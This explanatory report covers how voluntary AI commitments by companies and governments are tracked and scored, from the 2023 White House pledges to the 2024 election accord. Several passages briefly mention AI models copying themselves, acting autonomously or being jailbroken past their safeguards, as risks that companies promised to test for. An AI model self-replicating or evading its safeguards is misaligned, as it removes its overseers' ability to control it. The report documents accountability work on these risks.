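# Tracking voluntary AI commitments by developers and governments

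## What a voluntary AI commitment is and who keeps the record

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise about artificial intelligence that no law requires and no court enforces as such. Companies have made most of the well-known ones, usually because a government asked. In 2023 the White House collected promises on testing and security from leading developers, and in May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a more detailed set at a summit in Seoul. Governments also make commitments, for instance when ministers sign a summit declaration. Most commitments concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

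Nobody can sue over a broken voluntary commitment, so accountability depends largely on whether someone kept the wording and later checked whether the promise was met. Civil servants, archivists, university researchers, campaigners and one individual with a website do this work. Some run trackers, which are dated public records of what a company or state promised and what it has done since. Others publish scorecards, which also rate performance with grades or percentages.

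### Laws, contracts and statements of values

A law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it, and a regulator or a court applies it. A contract rests on agreement, like a voluntary commitment, but it is made with a particular party who gives something in return and can sue if it is broken. The terms of service on an AI company's website are a contract with its users, but the safety policy on the same site generally is not. A statement of values has no more legal force than a voluntary commitment, and it doesn't name any action that an outsider could check.

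In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies undertake to develop a regime of red-teaming (organised attempts to make a system misbehave) "for all major public releases of new models within scope". An outsider can pick a release and ask whether the company ran such tests and what it published about them. By contrast, nobody can keep or break the first of the ten Dumfries House Principles, "AI is an essential engine of human progress". King Charles III and a group of technology executives launched the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) sets them out in full.

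The line between voluntary and binding commitments is not always clear in practice, and journalists use the word "binding" loosely. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the White House's AI task force and leading developers had agreed "binding" deadlines under an accord of September 2026. According to the same article, it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one. A deadline with no known penalty is still a voluntary commitment, though it is much easier to check than most.

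Some promises also apply only under a condition. AI Lab Watch, a website on what AI companies do about safety, has argued that if a measure is costly and would be useless for one company to take alone, the company should commit to it on condition that all other frontier developers give assurance of doing the same. If the record omits that condition, a company that doesn't act because the others gave no assurance will wrongly appear to have broken its promise.

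### What a usable entry contains

An entry in a tracker starts with the exact text of the commitment, because a paraphrase can easily turn "should" into "will". It then gives the name of whoever made the promise, which can be ambiguous. Google is on the list of companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments, but the people who worked on the Dumfries House Principles came from Google DeepMind, its AI subsidiary. Whoever writes the entry has to decide whether a promise by one covers the other, or at least flag the question. Recording the recipient needs similar care. Companies made the 2023 promises to a particular administration, and once that administration has left office, it is unclear who may hold the companies to them.

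A commitment's scope is the set of models and activities it applies to. The Seoul text, for example, covers only frontier models and systems, so a company's failure to test a small translation model has no bearing on whether it complied. A deadline is the part most often missing. The Seoul companies did accept one, promising to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

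People who track commitments also have to decide what will count as evidence, preferably before looking at anyone's conduct. Otherwise they can pick evidence to suit their verdict. Researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments had to break eight promises into 30 indicators, each a single checkable question, before grading companies.

The last two parts are clerical. Each check needs its own date, since a company that had published nothing in March may have complied by June. The entry also needs archived copies of the promise and the evidence, stored where the company or government concerned cannot edit them.

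### Who keeps the record

The body that makes a commitment usually publishes it on its own website. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit model evaluator, had entries for eleven such company documents in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind each gave two dates, one for first publication and one for the latest update. A company's own page is authoritative, but the company can replace the text at any time, and visitors see only the newest version unless the company also keeps the old ones.

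Government pages can be better in this respect. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a small change log. Officials published the page on 21 May 2024 and updated it on 7 February 2025, noting that they had added organisations to the list of those that had agreed. The note doesn't name them, so a reader who wants to know which companies were added later needs an older copy to compare. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the text that countries agreed at the first AI safety summit, also gives the date of its last update, 13 February 2025.

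AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, has an older copy of the Seoul list. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), whose text AGORA's editors collected on 22 September 2024, names 16 companies. The Chinese developer 01.AI is not among them, although METR counted it among the companies that had agreed. AGORA alone therefore gives the wrong list, and the current government page alone does not show when each company joined, but together they show both who joined and when.

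The same entry is a good source for the wording of the Seoul text but a poor one for its status, because AGORA was built for legislation. It lists the text as "proposed" and "not yet enacted", which makes sense for a bill but not for a voluntary commitment, which took whatever effect it will have on the day the companies agreed to it. The entry also attributes the proposal to a private-sector company, although its own summary describes an announcement on behalf of two governments. The editors mark the summary as awaiting review by a second editor and send readers to the official source for the current version.

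The White House replaces its website when the presidency changes hands, so the September 2023 commitments are now on an archived copy of the Biden administration's site at the US National Archives. Because that copy won't change, it is the safest source for the original wording, but it doesn't record what any company did afterwards.

AI Lab Watch is a record kept by one person. Its author, who described the project at launch as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated, collected actions that frontier developers could take to improve safety and then evaluated some developers against them. A separate page lists the companies' commitments. The author sensibly chose not to connect that list to the scorecard, so a reader can use it without accepting the grades. The announcement also names commitments that no company had made, which official pages never do. The author meant to keep the page up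 to date and asked readers to report omissions. The updates depend on that intention alone, so if the page has no recent edit, a commitment missing from it may still have been made.

Other record-keepers watch for edits. The Midas Project, which describes itself as a watchdog nonprofit working to ensure that AI benefits everybody, runs a section called Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' policies. Software saves a copy of a policy page at set intervals and compares it with the previous one. If the words differ, a person reads the change and judges whether it matters. Open Terms Archive, which monitors the terms of online services, has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since 11 November 2025 for its collection on generative AI. Those documents mostly govern how people may use the products, so they are closer to contracts than to safety promises, but the same technique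 works for both.

Edit logs show when a company quietly removes a sentence, but finding out whether it ignores a sentence it has kept requires looking at its conduct. Logs can also stop, as happened with a larger collection of the same type, Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, which followed 141 documents from 48 services. It began in September 2023 as a project of the law school clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, passed to volunteers when the research ended, and closed on 1 December 2025. At least 36 of its services have no entry in the newer collection.

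Finally, some hubs let organisations report on themselves. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that several large technology companies founded in 2016, opened one in July 2026 called the Global AI Progress Hub. Self-reporting is useful because only the company knows how it tested an unreleased model or guarded its model weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone who has them can use to run the model). The Seoul text allows companies to keep some of this from the public if disclosure would raise risks or reveal too much commercial information. But a company that reports on itself chooses what to include, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a gap in the report means that nothing happened or that the company left something out. Such reports are best logged as claims attributed to the company until someone else confirms them.

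### A worked entry: the Dumfries House Principles

The newest case, an awkward one, began on 17 September 2026, when King Charles brought AI executives together at Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Ayrshire, Scotland. Confidential talks followed, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, published ten principles at a palace reception. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

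The hard question for a tracker is who, if anyone, made a commitment. News reports disagree about what the companies did in the case of King Charles's AI guidelines. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the guidelines were "developed with" Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* and Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) report that the firms agreed to them. The BBC's headline, which Thesis9 reproduces among its sources, is that tech giants "agree to 10 rules". LaCasse, citing the BBC, goes further and calls the companies "signatories". Freedom Bunker, however, reported that none of them had formally signed, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google,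 Nvidia and OpenAI*, found no list of signatories in the five-page text.

The organisers' pages support the cautious reading. The Ditchley Foundation names no signatories and refers to "participants from" six companies and others who contributed to the development of the principles. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), a notice from the King's Foundation, thanks those who attended the summit and contributed, but names no company. According to Freedom Bunker, royal sources told the Press Association that the companies' part in the drafting and their presence at the reception show voluntary support. These accounts are consistent with the companies having agreed in the everyday sense without anyone signing anything, so "signatories" looks like a loose paraphrase of "agree".

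A careful entry, as of 5 December 2026, would look something like this:

| Part of the record | What a tracker could log | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Ten principles with practical implications under each, in a five-page document | Nothing, once the tracker has saved the file |
| Who promised | People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed | Whether any company is bound as a company |
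| To whom | The King hosted the launch | No named recipient |
| Scope | AI in both the digital and the physical world | Which models, products or companies |
| Deadline | None | |
| Evidence | No reporting duty | What would count as compliance |
| Checks | 5 December 2026: entry opened, no conduct to assess | |
| Archived copy | Ditchley's announcement and the linked file | |

The archived copy is more urgent here than usual because Ditchley's announcement links to the text on an outside file-sharing site, and such links break. Relying on press reports instead would be risky because they differ on the wording. Infobae, writing in Spanish and drawing on The Guardian, reported that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems *will* require international agreement, while Freedom Bunker's version was that they *should* require it. Depending on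 the wording, the principles either describe an obstacle or recommend a treaty.

The evidence of support also varies by company. OpenAI's is the firmest because George Osborne, who leads its work with national governments, said in Ditchley's announcement, "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the principles an "important initiative", according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took part in September but, according to Freedom Bunker, did not attend the launch. A tracker could log each of these facts with a date under the company's name, but it could not record that all six companies made the same promise.

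A few passages in the text come close to being specific enough to check conduct against. Thesis9, relying on Politico, reported one that calls for a right of appeal to a person wherever AI plays a part in high-stakes decisions about health, justice, education or security. Freedom Bunker described another under which decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty must remain human decisions, not ceremonial sign-offs. Both could be turned into indicators, but hospitals, courts and armies make these decisions, while the companies involved sell the tools. If a hospital bought a model and removed the right of appeal, a tracker could fairly write that the outcome conflicts with principles the supplier helped to draft, but the record would not support writing that the supplier had broken its promise.

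Under the definitions above, the Dumfries House Principles belong with the statements of values for now, and their entry should note who has publicly welcomed them. If Ditchley publishes a list of signatories, or a company adopts a passage as its own policy, the entry should change category and keep the earlier version.

### Three ways a record might create pressure

A record of commitments can work through reputation, law or precedent. Journalists, customers, employees or investors can use it to show that a company has not kept its word. Legislatures can turn a recorded promise into a legal duty, and officials can treat a false public promise as deception of consumers or investors. Negotiators can treat the recorded wording as the minimum for the next agreement.

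A voluntary commitment can become a precedent for later ones, and its weaknesses can carry over with it. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that in the 2023 White House commitments the companies promised ways to identify AI-generated audio and visual content, but apparently not text. The Seoul commitments of May 2024, in AGORA's copy, include a promise about audio and visual content with the same gap. The next occasion to use a precedent may be the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI. His negotiators now have a text, drafted with the companies' help, that treats certain red lines as a matter for international agreement.

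The main dated commitments from 2023 to December 2026 are these:

| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Latest dated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | 16 companies in the end | Text now in the archive of the Biden White House site |
| From 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Individual developers | Eleven published by March 2025, some since revised |
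| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | States at the first AI safety summit | Page updated 13 February 2025 |
| 16 February 2024 | Accord on deceptive AI in the 2024 elections | Technology companies | |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies at first | More companies added to the official list, 7 February 2025 |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, White House | Major AI developers | Deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
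| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | No signatories on record | |

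## The 2023 White House commitments and the study that scored them

The oldest promises in that table were the first major ones that leading AI companies made to a government. The White House published their exact wording but set no deadlines, did not state what would count as evidence, and assigned nobody to check compliance. Journalists and academics later checked, mostly using information the companies had chosen to publish.

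### Eight promises and three rounds of signing

Seven companies made the commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. run internal and external red-teaming, covering among other things biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias
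2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that companies set up or join
3. protect unreleased model weights, by limiting access to staff who need it and running a programme to detect insider threats
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes
5. give users ways to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, such as watermarks or provenance data (a record attached to a file of where it came from)
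6. publish reports on significant new models, with their capabilities, limitations, safety tests, and appropriate and inappropriate uses
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about the technology

The commitments differ a lot in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can find out whether a company runs a bounty scheme, but it is much harder to decide whether it has kept the seventh promise, under which companies "commit generally" to goals such as protecting children and advancing privacy.

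Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

The White House changed the scope of the commitments between the first two rounds, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which graded all 16 companies. The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could have kept releasing new models that these commitments didn't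 cover. The September text instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". That makes more sense for the companies that joined in September, several of which were not competing at the frontier.

Both versions leave out a company's smaller models. In both, "current" could refer to the day a company signed or the day it releases a model. If it means the signing date, almost any later flagship is in scope. If it means the release date, a model counts only if it sets a new record, for the industry under the July text or for the company under the September one.

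The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. The closest thing to enforcement in the meantime was the administration's statement that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Wang and colleagues observe that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it.

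### Two checks after one year

On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies for details of their work under them. Six replied and Inflection declined to comment. The magazine also showed the replies to outside experts (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, 2024).

The companies did best on the testing commitment, which the magazine rated "Good". All six said that both staff and outsiders probed their models for flaws. Anthropic, for example, had tested Claude 3.5 with experts at the UK's AI Safety Institute before releasing it, and had let METR do an initial exploration of how autonomously the model could act. However, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted independent researchers to have broader access to the models.

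The verdict on information sharing was that companies needed to do more. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and Amazon and Meta had joined it. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, another of the reviewers, questioned whether working through a nonprofit that the companies funded was in the spirit of the promise, but saw some use in the forum because competitors normally can't share safety information with one another.

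Bommasani also complained that the replies described activities without showing their effects. Meta, Amazon and Anthropic reported working with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, but Bommasani wanted to see how this work reduced the risk to children. Bommasani could not tell whether the companies would have taken the same measures without the commitments. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

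A second check, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* in the AI policy publication Transformer, was harsher. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, who had assessed the companies for AI Lab Watch, said that most were technically meeting most of the commitments but that the implementation was often weak. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, excluded issues with its models. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman conceded that such schemes arguably complied because the wording was loose. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta responded that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

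Both articles are limited as records. The magazine relied mainly on what the companies told it, and *Transformer* focused on particular failings. Neither assessed every company with the same detailed questions or covered the September signatories.

### How the researchers graded sixteen companies

Jennifer Wang set out to do this in a paper with Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Bommasani, who had reviewed the replies for MIT Technology Review.

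The researchers based each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators on words quoted from the commitments. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, take steps to advance privacy, and take steps to protect children? Across 16 companies, that made 480 scores to assign.

A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator, and only documents gathered by 31 December 2024 counted. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it was fairer for companies to control their own scores. They first collected policies, research papers, press releases and system cards (documents released with a model that report its abilities, limits and safety tests). Then, for each company and indicator, they asked the AI search service Perplexity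 what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and checked the pages it returned.

Two of the four researchers graded every cell independently, recording a source and a quotation to justify each grade. They agreed on 363 of the 480 cells, or 75.6%, and all four settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous. The companies earned about half of the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The graders' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

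For indicators about a particular model, the researchers graded the company's flagship model at the end of 2024. This meant they did not have to decide what "current" means, although they acknowledge that other models may also have been in scope.

### The scores

A company's score is the number of indicators it met divided by 30. OpenAI met 25 (83.3%) and Apple met 4 (13.3%). No company met all 30. The table shows how four companies' points add up, using the individual grades the researchers published.

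| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3. Model weight security | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
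| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 24 | 20 | 11 |
| Score | | 83.3% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 36.7% |

The 16 companies scored worst on model weight security, earning 8 of 48 possible points (16.7%) across three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other eleven companies earned none. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats. Companies also did badly on rewards for outside reports, where they averaged 34.4% and eight scored zero.

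By contrast, all 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway. They also all got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group set up by a government agency. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that these six averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The July 2023 signatories also did better than the September group, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. These are largely the same finding, because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, level with Adobe and several other September signatories.

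Some of the gap between Forum members and other companies comes from the scoring. Forum membership was enough to earn two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Those two points are worth 6.7 percentage points, so they account for at most about a fifth of the gap. The researchers explain the July group's lead by saying that the commitments better fitted its existing business practices. The July group had a little more time than the September group, but both had at least 15 months.

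The researchers made three recommendations for future commitments. First, each commitment should state its goal precisely and specify what evidence would show that a company had met it. Second, governments should tailor commitments to particular companies or roles in the AI supply chain, instead of giving everyone the same list. The researchers noted that the Biden administration's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse partly do this, with different obligations for Meta and Microsoft because they run different platforms. Third, the public should be able to verify compliance, for example through a report from each company after six months.

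### Problems with the method

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find adequate public evidence, which does not show that the company broke its promise. They acknowledge this, noting that only the sixth commitment, which covers 7 of the 30 indicators, obliged companies to make such information public. A zero for a bounty scheme is still fairly damning, because a scheme that nobody can find is of little use. A zero for security measures is less so, because a company may have good reasons not to describe them. Amazon's zero for detecting insider threats carries the note "No evidence specific to Nova found", which leaves open whether a company-wide programme covers Nova, its flagship model.

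Conversely, a company could earn a point while doing something that undercuts the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. For consistency, the researchers credited constructive steps regardless of contrary conduct.

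OpenAI similarly benefited from the rules on evidence. Its 83% score measures what the company published about itself, and press reports did not count. It received full marks for red-teaming, although a whistleblower had told the Washington Post, as Transformer reported, that OpenAI planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. It also received both points for rewarding outside reports, despite Stein-Perlman's criticism of its bug bounty a few months earlier. The company may have changed the scheme in between, or the researchers may have read the commitment more leniently.

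Some commitments did not fit some of the companies. The researchers question the demand for weight security from companies that largely do not develop models. Companies without audio or image models got the watermark points by default. Anthropic got all four this way, and excluding those points, its score would be 20 out of 26, or 77%. The effect is largest at the bottom of the ranking. A company with no audio or image models that had only joined the Consortium would have scored 5 out of 30, or 16.7%, which is more than Apple, which has such models and got none of the four points. Apple had also had only five months to act before the cut-off date.

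Each commitment's weight in the total score depends on how many checkable phrases the White House happened to put in its paragraph. Public reporting counts for seven points and the security of model weights for three, though few people would weigh their importance that way. Giving the eight commitments equal weight would lower Amazon from 67% to about 61% and Anthropic from 80% to about 77%, but the four companies in the table above would stay in the same order. The weighting is therefore a reason to distrust small differences between scores, but not the overall ranking.

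The study's most serious gap is that it doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, a question Bommasani raised in 2024. The search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, so it could include actions taken more than six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did. To estimate the commitments' effect, researchers would need to grade the same companies on what they had published by June 2023, or grade similar companies that never signed.

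The Frontier Model Forum is probably the best candidate for a real effect of the commitments. In the second commitment, companies agreed to set up or join such a body, and four of them founded the Forum in the same month, though they might already have been planning it.

### Which average to cite

Wang and colleagues report different average scores. The average is 52% in the abstract on the conference's website, dated 15 October 2025. It is 54% in the conference paper's abstract, 53.3% in that paper's results section, and 52.3% in a longer version of the paper. Out of 480 points, 52.3% is 251 and 53.3% is 256, a net difference of five cells.

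Individual companies' scores differ more between the two versions than the average does. Microsoft scores 83.3% in the longer version and 73.3% in the conference paper, while Anthropic scores 83.3% and 80.0%. The conference figures appear to be correct, because Anthropic's published grades add up to 24 out of 30, or 80%, and the 74.4% average for Forum members, which both versions report, can be reproduced only with the conference figures.

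However, the conference paper has its own error. Its abstract gives 17% for weight security, or 8 of 48 points, while its results section gives 22.9%, or 11 points. One company with full marks would account for the three extra points, but according to the same passage no company got full marks.

These discrepancies are small, but citations will spread them. Someone who copies the average from the conference website will write 52%, someone who opens the paper will write 54% or 53%, and both will be citing the study accurately. A reader who sees two of these figures might conclude that the companies had improved, when only the researchers' grades had changed. It is safer to cite the version along with the figure, or to say that the companies met a little over half of the indicators.

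### When the founder, the president or the web page changes

The commitments don't cover what happens when the people involved leave, an issue that first came up at Inflection. Within a year of signing, its founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had left to lead AI work at Microsoft, and Inflection would not tell MIT Technology Review what it had done about its promises. Formally, his move changed neither company's commitments, because each had signed separately as a company.

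The study continued to grade Inflection, which received one of only two points awarded for empowering trust and safety teams, with the other going to Google. Three of the four Inflection documents in the study's references date from 2023, the year Inflection signed the commitments. A tracker that relies on company documents can therefore keep crediting a company for policies its former leaders wrote, unless someone checks that the policies are still in use.

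Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The companies' commitments were not part of that order and, as Wang and colleagues note, "were not undone". The commitments' text supports this reading, since the companies intended their promises to last until equivalent regulation arrived and did not tie them to an administration. It does not specify whether a state law would count as equivalent regulation, or who would decide. But the officials who had promised to remind the companies of their responsibilities were no longer in office.

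Within weeks, people disagreed over whether Anthropic had dropped its promises. The company had a page listing its voluntary commitments and what it had done about them, which Wang and colleagues recommended as an example to other companies. At launch, the page covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*.

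In early March 2025 The Midas Project, the watchdog that runs the Watchtower log, noticed that the 2023 White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company appeared to have given no notice and the 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse were still there. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

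Clark's public statement, as a co-founder, that the promise stands is clear evidence that Anthropic did not withdraw it. The deletion is weaker evidence, because a company can edit a web page for many reasons. A careful tracker would record the removal and the reply as separate dated events and leave the status of the commitment unchanged. The removal still made the promise harder to find, because Anthropic had told the public to look for its commitments on that page.

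It is harder to establish whether Anthropic put the entry back. An archived copy of the page (Anthropic, 2024) includes the White House commitments as the fourth of eight items in its closing list. The copy is dated 19 November 2024 but mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so it seems to show the page either shortly before the deletion or after a restoration.

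Later versions do not resolve the matter either. Under each topic, the page has a line of related commitments, and the 2023 pledge is missing from these lines in the versions dated 28 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 23 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But it was also missing from them in the archived copy, whose closing list did include it, so its absence from these lines does not show whether it was in the later closing lists. The July 2026 page links to archived material for each half-year since January 2025. Comparing the closing lists in those archives would show whether the pledge returned, and roughly when.

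## The 2024 election accord and the companies' replies

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of politicians and security officials, 20 technology companies announced an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It came seven months after the first White House commitments, was narrower, and had an end date. Executives from eight of the companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, presented it in person, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Seven more companies signed later, and ten of the 27 signatories also signed the White House commitments.

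### Eight promises for one year

The text, in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), applies to convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It leaves out AI-written text, research demos and models meant mainly for business customers. The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024":

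1. develop technology to reduce the risk, such as watermarks or signed data about a file's origin
2. assess their models for the risk
3. seek to detect such content on their platforms
4. seek to address what they detect "appropriately"
5. share good practice and explore sharing tools with one another
6. be open with the public about how they deal with such content
7. keep engaging with civil society groups, academics and other experts
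8. support efforts to make the public more aware and resilient

Most of the specific actions in the accord are only examples, introduced by phrases such as "might include" or "for instance", so a company could skip any one of them and still comply. The companies did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes. The Associated Press, in a report carried by TribLive, judged that this vagueness had probably helped to win over such a varied group. The signatories included the chip designer Arm and the antivirus company McAfee, neither of which runs a platform where people post videos.

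The accord did not require companies to report on any of this. Its promise of openness mentions telling the public about actions taken, but only as an example. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a democracy and voting rights group at New York University's law school, asked whether companies would report at least quarterly on their progress and spending (Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections*). In a separate 2024 article, the Brennan Center complained that the pledges were unenforceable and included no way to gauge progress.

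### A senator's letter, a web page and an email

On 14 May 2024, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent the companies a letter with nine questions and gave them ten days to reply. His office published the letter in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). Warner asked, among other things, whether the companies' licence terms required downstream products to keep origin data, how many people had engaged with their education campaigns, how victims of impersonation could report it, and whether platforms would join a shared database of offending content.

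Warner could not cite any duty to reply, but most companies did. In August, Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) reported 19 replies to 24 letters. Warner's release, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), now links to 20. The additional reply is probably from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, because its file name is dated 8 August, a day after the release. The release lists Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota as not having responded.

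Companies could also post progress reports on the accord's website. AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) contains 14 of them, covering February to September 2024, before the US presidential election in November.

In December 2024, the Brennan Center emailed all 27 signatories to ask what they had done under each numbered promise. Twelve responded, including Gen and Inflection, which had not answered Warner.

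Six companies contributed to all three records: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Another six (IBM, Intuit, Snap, Trend Micro, TrueMedia and X) replied only to Warner's letter, so the other two records contain nothing from them.

### What the companies reported

The replies to Warner were detailed in places. In OpenAI's reply, Makanju (2024), the company's head of global affairs, disclosed a tool that estimates whether an image came from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 generator, and conceded that it was less reliable at telling DALL·E 3's images from those of other AI models. ChatGPT was directing American users who asked where to vote to an official website. OpenAI did not provide engagement figures for any education campaign, although Warner had asked for them. X described how users could report impersonation and promoted Community Notes, which lets users add context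 to posts.

Warner said that many companies had clear policies against misuse but that there was "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" on enforcing them. He added that few had given victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and that the industry had no robust, standard way of sharing information about harmful content.

Each company chose what to cover on the accord's website. Microsoft gave the most figures, reporting more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, with more than 4,700 participants. Anthropic had tested how its models could be misused before elections in places including India, Mexico and the European Union. TikTok had begun reading and attaching Content Credentials, which are signed records of how a file was made and follow a standard from the industry coalition C2PA. Truepic, which makes authentication software, had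 helped verify the identities of over 8,000 US candidates.

Other entries had less to do with the accord. LG described ChatEXAONE, an assistant for its own employees that cites its sources, although the accord does not cover tools mainly for business use. Meta reported that it was moving its "AI info" label off the post and into a menu for content that AI tools had only edited, which arguably weakened its labelling. Meta deserves some credit for including this, since it could easily have left it out.

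### How the Brennan Center rated the replies

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (13 February 2025) reviewed all three sets of reports. The reviewers relied only on what the companies wrote and the pages they linked to, and took every claim as true, whereas the researchers who scored the White House commitments searched for evidence themselves.

The rules are in a methods appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). For each promise in each report, the reviewers chose one of four ratings:

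- **Met:** the company described specific actions covering most of the accord's examples.
- **Partly met:** it described something relevant but incomplete or vague.
- **Not met:** it sent no report, or its report did not address the promise.
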